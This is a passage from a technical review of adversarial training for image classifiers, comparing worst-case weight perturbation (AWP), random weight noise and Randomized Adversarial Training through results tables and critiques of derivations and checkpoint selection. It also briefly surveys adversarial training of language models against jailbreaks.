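1. Run ten-step PGD against the network with weights $\theta+v$. The change $v$ starts at zero, so by default the attack runs on the unaltered weights.
2. Hold the attacked images fixed and take one step of gradient ascent on the weights. If $g_l$ is the gradient of the batch's loss for layer $l$, the weight change is $v_l = \gamma\|\theta_l\|\,g_l/\|g_l\|$, which uses the whole permitted size.
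3. Compute the gradient for the update at $\theta+v$, on the same attacked images, take the usual step downhill, and subtract $v$ again.

Written out, the third step is

$$\theta \leftarrow (\theta+v) - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta+v,\,x+\delta,\,y) - v$$

The two copies of $v$ cancel, so the worst-case change affects only the point at which the optimiser computes the gradient, just as noise does in an update-only method. Without the subtraction, every batch would also shift the weights towards higher loss.

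A first-order approximation shows what this accomplishes. Moving each layer a distance $\gamma\|\theta_l\|$ straight uphill changes the loss to roughly

$$L(\theta+v) \approx L(\theta) + \gamma\sum_l \|\theta_l\|\,\|g_l\|$$

Lowering the altered loss thus means lowering the original loss and also preferring places where the slope is gentle in every layer.

AWP adds little computation. Standard adversarial training takes eleven gradient computations per batch, ten for the attack and one for the update, and AWP takes twelve. Wu and colleagues measured about 6% more training time.

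### What AWP gains

Wu and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with and without AWP on a ResNet-18, repeating each run five times. They reported results for the best and last networks of each run, tested with 20-step PGD and input changes of at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The figures are percentages.

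| Dataset | Training | Robust, best | Robust, last | Clean, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 52.79 | 44.44 | 85.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | With AWP | 55.39 | 54.73 | 82.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 27.22 | 20.82 | 56.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | With AWP | 30.71 | 30.28 | 54.19 |
| SVHN | Standard | 53.36 | 44.49 | 92.18 |
| SVHN | With AWP | 59.12 | 55.87 | 93.85 |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raises robust accuracy by 2.6 points when the best checkpoints are compared and by 10.3 points when the last ones are. Standard training loses more than eight points to robust overfitting by the end of the run, while AWP loses less than one. Stopping standard training at the right moment therefore gives most of the larger gain without AWP. The 2.6-point gain is still several times the variation between runs, but clean accuracy falls by 3.6 points.

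Common remedies for overfitting did not have the same effect. Wu and colleagues tried two penalties on large weights, as well as Cutout (which blanks out patches of each image) and mixup (which blends pairs of images). The best networks reached between 51.60% and 52.87%, no better than standard training, and the last ones reached between 47.37% and 50.37%.

AWP can also be combined with other forms of adversarial training. In the first version of the paper, adding AWP on the larger WideResNet-34-10 raises accuracy under 20-step PGD by 4.3 points for standard adversarial training, 2.3 for TRADES, and 1.8 for MART, which gives extra weight to misclassified images. The gain was also 1.8 points for RST, which adds 500,000 unlabelled images and trains a smaller WideResNet. The gains were smallest for the methods that were already most robust. Extra data also reduces overfitting, so it may leave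 AWP with less overfitting to correct.

The 3.1-point gain for TRADES under AutoAttack is no smaller than the gain under PGD, which is good evidence against gradient masking. Wu and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack, which did no more damage than the gradient attacks. Clean accuracy rose from 84.41% to 85.08% in the first version's experiments.

But flatness alone does not determine robustness. In the experiments in the paper's first version, standard training with AWP was most robust at γ = 0.01, while the loss was flattest at γ = 0.02. The larger weight change reduced the gap between training and test images but made the training images so hard to fit that test accuracy fell.

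### Moving the attack to the altered weights

The objective is defined with the attack on $\theta+v$, but the default algorithm attacks $\theta$. Wu and colleagues tested whether this shortcut matters by repeating the first two steps before each update. In the second round, PGD starts again from a random point and attacks the weights perturbed in the first round. Another ascent step then adjusts $v$, and the optimiser uses the latest adversarial images.

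One round gave 55.39% robust accuracy in the published version, and two or three rounds added little. In the first version, which used a shorter training run, one round gave 51.19% and extra rounds again helped only slightly. The additional attacks raise the number of gradient computations per batch from 12 for one round to 23 for two and 34 for three.

This is one of the few experiments that switch the attack from unaltered to altered weights while always using altered weights for the update, so it comes closer to testing the attack step than any of the PNI experiments. Nearly all of AWP's benefit remains when the perturbation affects only the update, so AWP does not need an attack on altered weights to work.

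It cannot show that random noise in the attack would be useless, for two reasons. First, the weight changes were tiny, and even smaller in the attack than in the update, so PGD probably finds nearly the same images as before. By default, the algorithm divides γ by the total number of ascent steps, so the second of two attacks runs on weights altered by half the limit, and the third of three on weights altered by two thirds of it. Second, the change is computed to raise the loss on a particular batch, so it lacks the unpredictability that might delay overfitting.

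Extra rounds also add ascent steps, which could hide a harmful effect of the altered attack. That seems unlikely, because Wu and colleagues separately tried five and ten ascent steps with a single attack, and robust accuracy barely changed. The strength of the attack on the images mattered far more, with AWP's robust accuracy falling from 51.19% to 43.68% when they cut the attack from ten steps to one.

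### Random noise in place of the worst case

Wu and colleagues also replaced the ascent step with random weight noise, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The published version covers values of γ from 0.0001 to 2. Random noise barely helped up to 0.3 and did harm from 0.6 upwards, where the noise is more than half as large as the weights.

It matters for the interpretation where this noise entered. In the first version, Wu and colleagues describe the order explicitly: they generated the adversarial example first and added the noise afterwards. The noise therefore affected the update and not the attack. The wider sweep in the published version presumably followed the same order, since it too exchanges only the kind of weight change. The first version compares four networks:

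| Training | Where the weights change | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nowhere | 46.36 |
| AWP | Update, worst case | 51.19 |
| Random weight noise | Update, random | 46.50 |
| PNI | Attack, update and test time, random | 42.73 |

The difference of 0.14 points between random noise and standard training is well within sampling error. When Wu and colleagues attacked PNI using gradients averaged over several noise draws, the network scored 3.6 points below standard adversarial training. This comparison provides a CIFAR-10 baseline that several other averaged-gradient tests of PNI lacked, and the result agrees with the ImageNet retest by Popovic and colleagues.

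The ablation is good evidence that small or moderate Gaussian noise in the update does little to improve PGD training, but it did not test noise in the attack. The PNI row includes attack noise, but combines it with noise in two other places and with learned noise levels, so it does not isolate the effect of attack noise either. Randomized Adversarial Training later produced a positive result for random noise.

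Wu and colleagues took networks from successive stages of standard training and measured the adversarial loss after changing their weights. Random changes left the loss about the same, which helps to explain why random noise had so little effect. A single ascent step on the weights raised the loss substantially, especially late in training.

The reason is mostly the number of dimensions. If the loss curves upwards steeply in only one direction in the layer with 36,864 weights, a worst-case change points along that direction. A random change of the same length spreads over all 36,864 dimensions, so its average effect on the loss is 36,864 times smaller. This effect grows with the square of the length, so the random change would have to be $\sqrt{36864} = 192$ times longer to match the worst-case one. For a worst-case γ of 0.005, the matching random γ is about 0.96, which is already in the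 harmful range. Real networks have more than one steep direction, so the true ratio should be smaller, but the calculation shows how random noise can be too weak at one size and too disruptive at the next.

PNI starts with noise a quarter as large as the spread of the layer's weights, or γ ≈ 0.25 for weights centred on zero. That is 50 times AWP's usual limit, but still within the range where random noise in the update barely helped.

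Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) report in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* that random perturbation has also consistently performed worse in practice than worst-case perturbation in ordinary training, where the inputs are not attacked, and that it needs to be much larger. Training with random noise is faster there because it requires no extra gradient, but the time saved hardly matters in adversarial training, where the attack takes up most of the computation.

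Random weight changes can also create altered training images without searching for harmful ones. DeepAugment, listed in the survey by Zhao and colleagues, adds noise to the weights of image-to-image networks, such as those that sharpen low-resolution pictures. These networks are separate from the classifier being trained, so DeepAugment does not show whether noise improves PGD against that classifier.

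### Weight changes for easy examples only

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, divided the attacked images by their current loss and computed the weight change from one group at a time. Using only images with a small loss was enough to eliminate robust overfitting, while using only those with a large loss failed to do so and lowered robust accuracy. These results conflict with the flatness explanation, under which resistance to weight changes should help on all training images.

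They concluded that AWP works mainly by stopping the network from memorising easy examples, and that resistance to weight changes is not valuable in itself. On a ResNet-18, a small weight change improved the best robust accuracy somewhat, while a large one reduced it markedly. They suggest that a network has to use some of its capacity to resist the weight change, which leaves less for resisting attacks on the input.

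Their refinement computes the attack on the unaltered weights and then takes up to ten ascent steps on the weights. At each step, only images whose loss is at most a threshold contribute to the gradient, and the search stops if there are none. The update then uses all the images in the batch.

The loss threshold is 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 4.0 for CIFAR-100. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label, these thresholds correspond to probabilities of 18.3% and 1.83%, about 1.8 times the 10% and 1% from random guessing. An image counts as easy once the probability of its correct label reaches this level. Few attacked images count as easy early in training, so the method behaves like standard adversarial training. The weight changes come in gradually as the network starts to fit the data.

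On a ResNet-18, the refinement reached 58.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, compared with 55.54% for AWP and 52.32% for standard training. The advantage is different under a stronger test. The next table gives results for a WideResNet-34-10. Its last column uses PGD with the Carlini and Wagner loss, which compares the score of the correct label with that of the highest-scoring wrong label.

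| Training | Clean (%) | 20-step PGD (%) | Carlini–Wagner loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.52 | 55.47 | 54.51 |
| Standard with AWP | 85.67 | 58.57 | 55.78 |
| Standard with the refinement | 86.86 | 62.87 | 56.62 |
| TRADES | 84.42 | 56.05 | 53.67 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.55 | 59.20 | 55.92 |
| TRADES with the refinement | 86.14 | 60.45 | 58.07 |

For standard training, the refinement's lead over AWP shrinks from 4.3 points under ordinary PGD to 0.8 under an attack with a different loss function. An attacker can choose the stronger attack, so the robustness of the network trained with the refinement is at most 56.62%. Its accuracy differs by more than six points between the two attacks, so ordinary PGD is a poor guide to its robustness, although Yu and colleagues regarded the consistent improvements as evidence against masking. The result for TRADES is more convincing, because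 the lead over AWP grows from 1.3 to 2.2 points and clean accuracy also improves.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the original claim that AWP helps when training uses extra data. For RST, Yu and colleagues measured 61.14% without AWP and 60.55% with it under the Carlini–Wagner loss, whereas Wu and colleagues had reported a rise from 60.47% to 61.97%. The refinement reached 62.03%. With 500,000 additional images, all the differences are small, and it is uncertain whether AWP helps or hurts.

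The effect on memorisation is clearer in a related method that uses weight changes to raise the loss on easy images. *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) tracked a ResNet-18 trained with this method for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. By the end, the network gave the correct label an average probability of about 0.4 on training data, and 20% of the training images had a loss below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability above 0.61. Adding temporal ensembling, which uses the network's averaged earlier predictions as extra training targets, brought no further gain in robust accuracy, as would be expected of two methods that both restrain overconfidence.

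Flatness and memorisation are hard to separate fully, since a network that memorises its training images also tends to have a sharp loss around them. But the experiments with separate groups of images are evidence against the simplest version of the flatness argument. They also strengthen the case that the benefit comes from altering the weights for the update, because Yu and colleagues always computed their attacks on the unaltered weights.

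### When random noise does better

Random noise can beat worst-case weight changes when the goal is to keep a network working after its own weights become inaccurate, as happens on analog chips that store weights as electrical conductances. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained networks for this goal in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, without attacking the inputs. For the worst-case change they used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which, like AWP, moves the weights one step in the direction that increases the loss before each update, but uses clean images.

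They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with various amounts of random noise and various SAM step sizes, then tested each with Gaussian noise on its weights. The noise levels are relative to the largest weight in each filter. The table shows the accuracy of each method's best setting at each noise level.

| Test noise | Ordinary training (%) | Random noise (%) | SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.31 | 78.96 | 81.15 |
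| 0.02 | 77.24 | 77.65 | 79.12 |
| 0.03 | 71.95 | 76.26 | 76.82 |
| 0.05 | 56.21 | 71.04 | 66.51 |
| 0.07 | 47.09 | 61.36 | 53.61 |

SAM does better than random training when there is little or no noise at test time, but much worse when there is a lot. Without test noise, which is how an AWP network runs, random training is no better than ordinary training. This matches the random-noise ablation of AWP, although the task is different.

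At every nonzero level of test-time noise, training with somewhat more noise than that level gave higher accuracy than matching it. Jacobson and colleagues support this with a two-term bound on the test loss. More training noise raises the first term, the noisy training loss, but lowers the second, which depends on the size of the weights relative to the noise. The best amount of training noise can therefore exceed the noise at test time.

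They trace SAM's trouble with large weight changes to shrinking gradients. A long step uphill often lands in a flat region with high loss, where the gradient is too small to guide the update. Early in training, this can almost halt progress. Starting with no weight change and increasing it gradually allowed larger changes later. At a test noise of 0.07, increasing the change with the square of the training time raised SAM from 53.61% to 60.24% and random training from 61.36% to 65.27%.

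Yu and colleagues' threshold has a similar effect, since it also postpones weight changes until the network fits some of its images. Both results suggest that the timing of a weight change matters as well as its size. Wu and colleagues did not explore timing when they compared random and worst-case changes at a fixed γ. A growing schedule might therefore improve random noise in adversarial training too, but the 2026 experiments measured only resistance to altered weights, not resistance to attacks on the input.

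### Text classifiers and language models

Words cannot change by a small amount, so adversarial training of text models needs a different kind of attack. A common one alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network. In *Weight Perturbation as Defense against Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022), Xu, Li and colleagues combined such changes with perturbations of a text classifier's weights, and reported better resistance to attacks that replace words with synonyms. Like AWP, their method perturbed the weights in addition to attacking the input.

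Recent adversarial training for large language models focuses on other parts of the procedure. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2025), the attack step adjusts adversarial embeddings over many iterations while the model's weights stay fixed. The update step then trains a small set of added weights so that the model refuses the harmful request and remains useful on ordinary ones. These are the same two steps used for image classifiers, and neither adds noise.

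*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) generates new attacks in each round with full access to the latest version of the model. It changes the training update instead of how the attacks are crafted. The attacked model writes a response, and a frozen copy that sees only the original request supplies the target probabilities for each next word. This teaches the model to return to a refusal even after it has begun to comply.

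Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, also build on attacks in the embedding space, but give harder adversarial examples more influence on the loss. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, found that weight changes should target the easy examples. The two findings need not conflict, since the finding by Yu and colleagues concerns which examples the model should not memorise rather than which it learns from. None of these three methods uses random weight noise, so whether such noise would help a language model resist attack remains an open question.

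## Attacks on randomly perturbed weights: Randomized Adversarial Training

When Wu and colleagues added random noise to the weights in the update step alone, robust accuracy barely changed. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion*, put random noise in the attack step and added penalties to the update that are meant to substitute for noise there. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, they reported 1.2 points more robust accuracy than TRADES, and the same gain over the stronger baseline of TRADES with AWP when they added their method to it. This is the closest any published method comes to testing noise in the attack alone, but it changes both the attack and the update, and Jin and colleagues did not report a run that would separate the two effects.

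### One noisy copy per batch

Randomized Adversarial Training builds on TRADES. For each batch of 128 images, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw one Gaussian number for every weight, with standard deviation 0.01, and add these numbers to the weights. All the images in the batch share this noisy copy of the network.
2. Shift each image by a tiny random amount. Without this shift the attack could not start, because the difference between two outputs is at its minimum when the two images are identical, and the gradient there is zero.
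3. Take ten PGD steps of size 2/255 against the noisy copy, looking for the altered image whose output differs most from the output on the clean image. The noisy copy supplies both outputs, and the noise stays the same for all ten steps.
4. Discard the noise and update the original weights, using the altered images and a loss with extra terms.

The finished network has no noise in it, so AutoAttack can test it in the usual way.

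Jin and colleagues draw the noise once per batch to save computation, and point out that an epoch has many batches (391 for 50,000 training images). Each image is attacked once per epoch, so 200 epochs of training expose it to attacks on 200 different noisy copies of the model. But every step within an attack uses the same noise, and Gubri and colleagues found that weight noise helped attacks to transfer only when they redrew it at every step. If the noise in Randomized Adversarial Training helps, it is probably because it varies between batches.

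The size of the noise relative to the weights depends on the layer, although Jin and colleagues describe the noise as small. The widest layers of a WideResNet-34-10 apply 3×3 filters to 640 channels, and a standard initialisation gives their weights a typical size of $\sqrt{2/5760} \approx 0.019$, so noise of 0.01 is about half the size of the weights. In a layer with only 16 input channels, the same rule gives weights of about 0.12, and the noise is 8% of their size. These figures are rough because training changes the weights. Still, noise at half the size of the weights is well above AWP's usual limit of 0.5%, and not far below the 60% at which Wu and colleagues found that random noise in the update did harm.

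Jin and colleagues motivate their method by noting that adversarial examples depend on the current weights, which in turn depend on earlier adversarial examples. A poorly trained network may therefore produce misleading examples that push training further off course. A single noisy copy of such a network is unlikely to be better than the original, but using many copies might stop training from following the quirks of one exact set of weights. Jin and colleagues see the method similarly, comparing it to averaging the weights from several points in training, which also smooths the path the weights take.

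### From noisy weights to three terms

The objective behind the algorithm is TRADES with noise in its second part:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(f(\theta+\nu,x),\,f(\theta+\nu,x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

As before, $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and β is 6, a common choice for TRADES. The loss on clean images uses the weights without noise. Jin and colleagues first include noise in this loss, then drop it because they consider it too small to matter there.

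In this objective, the maximum is inside the average over ν, so each draw of the noise has its own worst-case image. The algorithm instead finds δ for one draw, then tries to reduce the average difference over all draws on that same image, so the two steps use independent draws. An image crafted for one noisy copy of the model is generally not the worst for the others, so the update targets a smaller quantity than the objective.

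Averaging over all draws directly would take many passes through the network. Jin and colleagues instead expand the output around the noise-free weights with a Taylor series:

$$f(\theta+\nu,x)\approx f(\theta,x)+\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x)^\top\nu+\tfrac12\,\nu^\top\nabla^2_\theta f(\theta,x)\,\nu$$

The three parts are the output itself, its slope in the direction of the noise and its curvature in that direction. The update then compares the clean and attacked images on each part separately. Writing $f$ for the output on the clean image and $f'$ for the output on the attacked one, both at the weights θ, the loss is

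$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,D(f,f')+\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\nu D\big(\nabla f^\top\nu,\,\nabla f'^\top\nu\big)+\frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu D\big(\nu^\top\nabla^2 f\,\nu,\;\nu^\top\nabla^2 f'\,\nu\big)$$

Here η sets the strength of the extra terms, not the learning rate. The β term, which Jin and colleagues call the zeroth term, is the usual TRADES penalty. The first-order term is small when a slight change to the weights moves the two outputs in the same way. The second-order term is small when the two outputs also curve in the same way as the weights change.

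A network with one noisy weight illustrates the purpose of the first-order term. Suppose the noise moves this weight up or down by 0.01 with equal probability. Without noise, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.80 on the clean image and 0.50 on the attacked one, a gap of 0.30. The clean probability has a slope of 2 with respect to the weight, and the attacked probability has a slope of 12. Moving the weight up gives 0.82 and 0.62, a gap of 0.20, and moving it down gives 0.78 and 0.38, a gap of 0.40. The average gap is still 0.30, but the average squared gap is 0.10 instead of 0.09. The extra 0.01 comes entirely from the difference in slopes, since $(10\times0.01)^2=0.01$. Reducing this term keeps the network's clean and attacked outputs close together even when its weights move slightly.

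### Does the loss split into a sum?

The derivation needs one more step, because the Taylor series splits the *output* into three parts, while the algorithm splits the *loss*. Jin and colleagues justify this with Jensen's inequality, arguing that the loss is locally convex. From this they conclude that

$$D(a+b,\;a'+b')\;\le\;D(a,a')+D(b,b')$$

so that the sum of the separate terms is an upper bound on the loss they want to reduce. Jensen's inequality, however, is about averages. For a convex $D$ it gives

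$$D\Big(\frac{a+b}{2},\;\frac{a'+b'}{2}\Big)\;\le\;\frac{D(a,a')+D(b,b')}{2}$$

The inequality for sums also requires subadditivity. A convex function is subadditive if multiplying all its inputs by any positive factor multiplies the result by the same factor. Squared distance is convex but doesn't scale this way, since doubling the inputs quadruples it. For example, if $a - a' = b - b' = 1$, the left side of the claimed inequality is 4 and the right side is 2.

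The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES normally uses for $D$, has the property when its inputs are lists of positive numbers. But the first- and second-order terms are changes in the output. If the outputs are probabilities, these changes sum to zero, so some must be negative, which makes the divergence undefined.

Jin and colleagues used cross-entropy in their experiments and describe it as including a normalisation. If that means first converting each list into probabilities with softmax, the inequality can fail again. Suppose there are two classes, and one output favours the first class by a score of 3 while the other favours the second by 3. Their cross-entropy is 2.91. Adding two such pairs gives leads of 6 and a cross-entropy of 5.99, which is more than twice 2.91.

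There is a better argument for the first-order term, at least if $D$ is squared distance. Let $r$ be the gap between the two outputs and $s$ the gradient of that gap with respect to the weights. Because the noise averages to zero, the cross terms disappear:

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(r+s^\top\nu)^2\big]=r^2+\sigma^2\|s\|^2$$

This is an equality and does not rely on convexity. It also shows that, to this order, noise in the update would add to TRADES a penalty on how strongly the gap depends on the weights.

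The second-order term is harder to justify, because the square of the perturbation does not average to zero. In the one-weight example, suppose the attacked probability also curves downwards, with a second derivative of −400, so that moving the weight either way lowers the probability by a further 0.02. The gaps become 0.22 and 0.42, and the average squared gap is 0.1124. The three separate terms, with the factor of one half on the last, add up to $0.09+0.01+0.0008=0.1008$. The supposed upper bound is below the true value because it leaves out the product of the gap and its curvature.

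The algorithm does not minimise the bound. Carrying β through the derivation would give the three terms weights of 6, 6 and 3, but the default settings are 6, 0.2 and 0.1, so the two extra terms are 30 times weaker than in the derivation. The method can still work, as many useful penalties do without a proof, but support for the extra terms has to come from the experiments.

### What the update computes in practice

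Even the three-term loss takes too much computation to evaluate exactly, because a large network has so many second derivatives. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues simplify it in two stages.

They begin by treating each term as a distance between derivatives. For independent noise on every weight, the natural measure of how much the gap in output $j$ depends on the weights $W_{ji}$ feeding into it is a sum of squares. Jin and colleagues square the sum instead:

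$$\sum_i\Big(\frac{\partial r_j}{\partial W_{ji}}\Big)^2\quad\text{becomes}\quad\Big(\sum_i\frac{\partial r_j}{\partial W_{ji}}\Big)^2$$

The sum of the squared derivatives and the square of their sum can differ a great deal. If two weights have derivatives of 3 and −3, the first is 18 and the second is zero. The simplified version measures sensitivity to noise that moves all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same amount, whereas the attack uses independent noise for each weight.

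Next, Jin and colleagues replace the square itself with two cross-entropy losses. The first is between the list of summed derivatives and the network's output on the attacked image. The second is between the same list with its signs reversed and the output on the clean image. This relies on the loose heuristic that raising an output tends to shrink the corresponding gap in slopes. In their conference slides, they describe the approximation more simply as bringing the first derivatives close together, and likewise the second derivatives.

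Neither the random draw ν nor its standard deviation appears in the resulting formulas, so the update as written contains no random noise. It is an ordinary update with two deterministic penalties, and only the attack uses random weights.

This helps explain why the method brought gains when random noise in the update had earlier failed. Wu and colleagues sampled noise and computed the gradient at the noisy weights, so the size of the noise determined how much it affected training. In Randomized Adversarial Training, the strength of the penalties is set directly by η, which has no fixed relation to the noise. The penalties could be weaker or much stronger than the effect of real noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

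### Results under AutoAttack

Jin and colleagues ran their main experiments on WideResNet-34-10, using TRADES and TRADES with AWP as baselines. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 84.65 | 56.68 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | With first-order term | 85.51 | 58.34 | 54.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | With both terms | 85.98 | 58.47 | 54.2 |
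| CIFAR-10 | TRADES with AWP | 85.17 | 59.64 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | With first-order term | 86.10 | 61.47 | 57.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | With both terms | 86.12 | 61.45 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 60.22 | 32.11 | 26.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | With first-order term | 63.01 | 33.26 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | With both terms | 62.93 | 33.36 | 27.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES with AWP | 60.38 | 34.09 | 28.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | With first-order term | 63.98 | 35.36 | 29.8 |
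| CIFAR-100 | With both terms | 64.71 | 35.73 | 30.2 |

The rows with extra terms all include noise in the attack. With both terms, robust accuracy rises by 1.0 to 1.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.0 to 4.3 points. Since both rise, the method is not simply trading one for the other, as one can do by changing β. The CIFAR-10 baselines are credible because they are consistent with the RobustBench figures for the same methods and network.

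Most of the improvement comes from the first-order term. Adding the second-order term changes the AutoAttack score by at most 0.4 points, and lowers it slightly on CIFAR-100 without AWP.

The gain persists under AutoAttack, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain it. Jin and colleagues also tried RayS, an attack that uses only the network's predicted label. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES kept 56.06% accuracy against it, and one trained with their method kept 57.03%. On the SVHN house-number dataset, adding the method to AWP also raised accuracy from 63.80% to 66.16% under PGD attacks transferred from a separate network.

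Results on other networks were more mixed. On MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 46.4% to 47.8% with TRADES and from 47.7% to 49.4% with AWP added. VGG-16, an older design, gained only 0.1 and 0.2 points in the same two settings, although its clean accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.9 points. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change to the image instead of to each colour value, a ResNet-18 with AWP gained 0.4 to 0.7 points across three datasets.

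Clean accuracy improves most consistently, while the gain in robustness ranges from almost nothing to about 1.5 percentage points. The best CIFAR-10 result, 57.4%, was good for this network in 2023, though RobustBench already had a 58.04% entry from 2022.

Jin and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter solutions. They plotted the loss around randomly chosen test images for TRADES and for their own method, and the surfaces for their method look smoother. But the axes of these plots are changes to the image, one along the sign of the gradient and one in a random direction. A flat surface therefore means that the loss responds weakly to small changes in the input, which is close to the definition of robustness. Their argument is about flatness with respect to the weights, so testing it would require perturbing the weights.

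### The cost

Jin and colleagues timed the training of the WideResNet-34-10 on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor:

| Training | Seconds per epoch | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1,666 | 12,875 |
| With first-order term | 2,161 | 20,629 |
| With both terms | 2,362 | 26,409 |

The full method takes 42% longer and needs twice the memory. Training for 200 epochs takes about five and a half days instead of just under four. Jin and colleagues acknowledged this overhead as a limitation and planned to reduce it and to try the method on larger datasets. AWP offers a much better trade-off, adding about three points to TRADES for roughly 6% more training time.

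Nearly all of the extra time and memory must go to the derivative terms, because drawing one set of random numbers per batch takes very little of either. It would therefore be useful to know how much of the gain, if any, comes from the noise in the attack. If most of it does, anyone could get most of the benefit with almost no extra computation. The second-order term is especially hard to justify, since it adds 201 seconds and almost 6 GB of memory for a few tenths of a point at best.

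### How reliable are the gains?

Each figure is the average of three runs. Jin and colleagues leave out the standard deviations because all were below 0.40 points. Even if they were 0.40, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 0.33, so a gain of 1.2 points is unlikely to be chance variation between runs. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the improvement also appears on both datasets and with both baselines.

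The choice of checkpoint is more worrying. Jin and colleagues saved the network at every epoch from 100 to 110 and from 150 to 160, and at every fifth epoch between and after those ranges, for a total of 37 saved networks per run. They reported the highest robust accuracy that any of these reached. The clean accuracy comes from the network with the best score under 20-step PGD, so the numbers in one row may come from different networks. They mention no separate validation images for choosing among the networks. Picking the best of 37 scores on the test set inflates the result, especially for a method whose scores fluctuate more. If they treated the baselines the same way, much of the inflation cancels out, though perhaps not all. The procedure also hides how much robust overfitting each method shows by the end of training.

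The scores fluctuate with η. Jin and colleagues chose its value by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five settings. The table adds a TRADES baseline from a later paper, *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which used the same network design and training schedule. Scores are percentages.

| Strength η | Clean, first-order | AutoAttack, first-order | Clean, both terms | AutoAttack, both terms |
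|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.89 | 48.6 | 82.89 | 48.6 |
| 0.05 | 83.19 | 48.2 | 83.25 | 48.4 |
| 0.1 | 82.86 | 49.3 | 83.47 | 49.7 |
| 0.2 | 83.55 | 48.8 | 84.13 | 50.3 |
| 0.3 | 83.96 | 49.7 | 84.27 | 48.9 |
| 0.4 | 83.93 | 48.6 | 84.14 | 49.6 |

Jin and colleagues read this as accuracy rising and then falling as η grows. Clean accuracy fits that pattern reasonably well, but the AutoAttack scores go up and down. With both terms, the score drops by 1.4 points between η = 0.2 and 0.3, then recovers half of that drop at 0.4. There is no obvious reason for a smooth change in a penalty to cause this, and jumps of this size suggest that the AutoAttack scores are noisier than the stated standard deviations imply.

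Jin and colleagues set η to 0.3 for the first-order version and 0.2 for the version with both terms, the settings with the highest AutoAttack scores. At its best setting, the version with both terms beats TRADES by 1.7 points. Averaged over all five settings, its advantage is 0.8 points, and the first-order version's is 0.3 points. The true effect on this network is probably closer to these averages than to the best case. The WideResNet results are less prone to this selection bias, because they reused the η chosen on the smaller network.

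Jin and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for the ResNet-18 with η at 0.2. When comparing their method with weight averaging, they cite their table for accuracies of 55.13% under PGD and 50.8% under AutoAttack, but the table has 54.91% and 50.3%. Both pairs are above the 52.14% and 49.44% they quote for weight averaging, so the conclusion stands, but the lead under AutoAttack is 1.4 points using the figure in the text and 0.9 using the one in the table.

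### The run that is missing

To find out what noise in the attack contributes, one would train four networks, with and without the noise and with and without the extra terms. For WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, the published AutoAttack scores fill only two of the four places:

| | Ordinary TRADES update | Update with both extra terms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the exact weights | 53.0% | Not reported |
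| Attack on noisy weights | Not reported | 54.2% |

Without its extra terms, the algorithm produces the network for the lower left corner, which is TRADES with noise added only in the attack step. Jin and colleagues list this zeroth-order version as one of three ways to run the algorithm. They describe it as "almost the same as TRADES", so they use TRADES as the baseline instead. But the two differ only in the attack noise, so this choice leaves out the one comparison that would have measured the noise's effect.

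The supplementary experiments do not separate the effects of the two changes either. One uses standard adversarial training instead of TRADES on a ResNet-18, and the modifications raise AutoAttack accuracy from 47.1% to 48.7% and clean accuracy from 82.41% to 83.56%. This is evidence that the gain does not depend on TRADES, but the modified network again has both changes.

The sweep over η gives some indirect evidence about the effect of the attack noise, because it varied only the strength of the penalties and kept the noise the same. At η = 0.05, the penalties are at a quarter or less of their default strength, so the networks should be fairly close to having attack noise alone. Their AutoAttack scores of 48.2% and 48.4% are slightly below the 48.6% for TRADES, while their clean accuracy is about 0.3 points higher. A slightly weakened training attack would produce this pattern, which is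 a milder form of what happened with PNI. The differences are too small to establish that the noise does harm, but they suggest that it contributes little and that the gains at higher settings come mostly from the penalties.

That inference is weak because the scores jump by more than a point between neighbouring settings, which makes them a poor basis for estimating the score at zero. The noise and the penalties might also work only in combination. The missing experiment would settle the question and would be easy to run. The code is public, and the zeroth-order version computes no extra derivatives, so it should train in about the same time as TRADES.

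### Later comparisons

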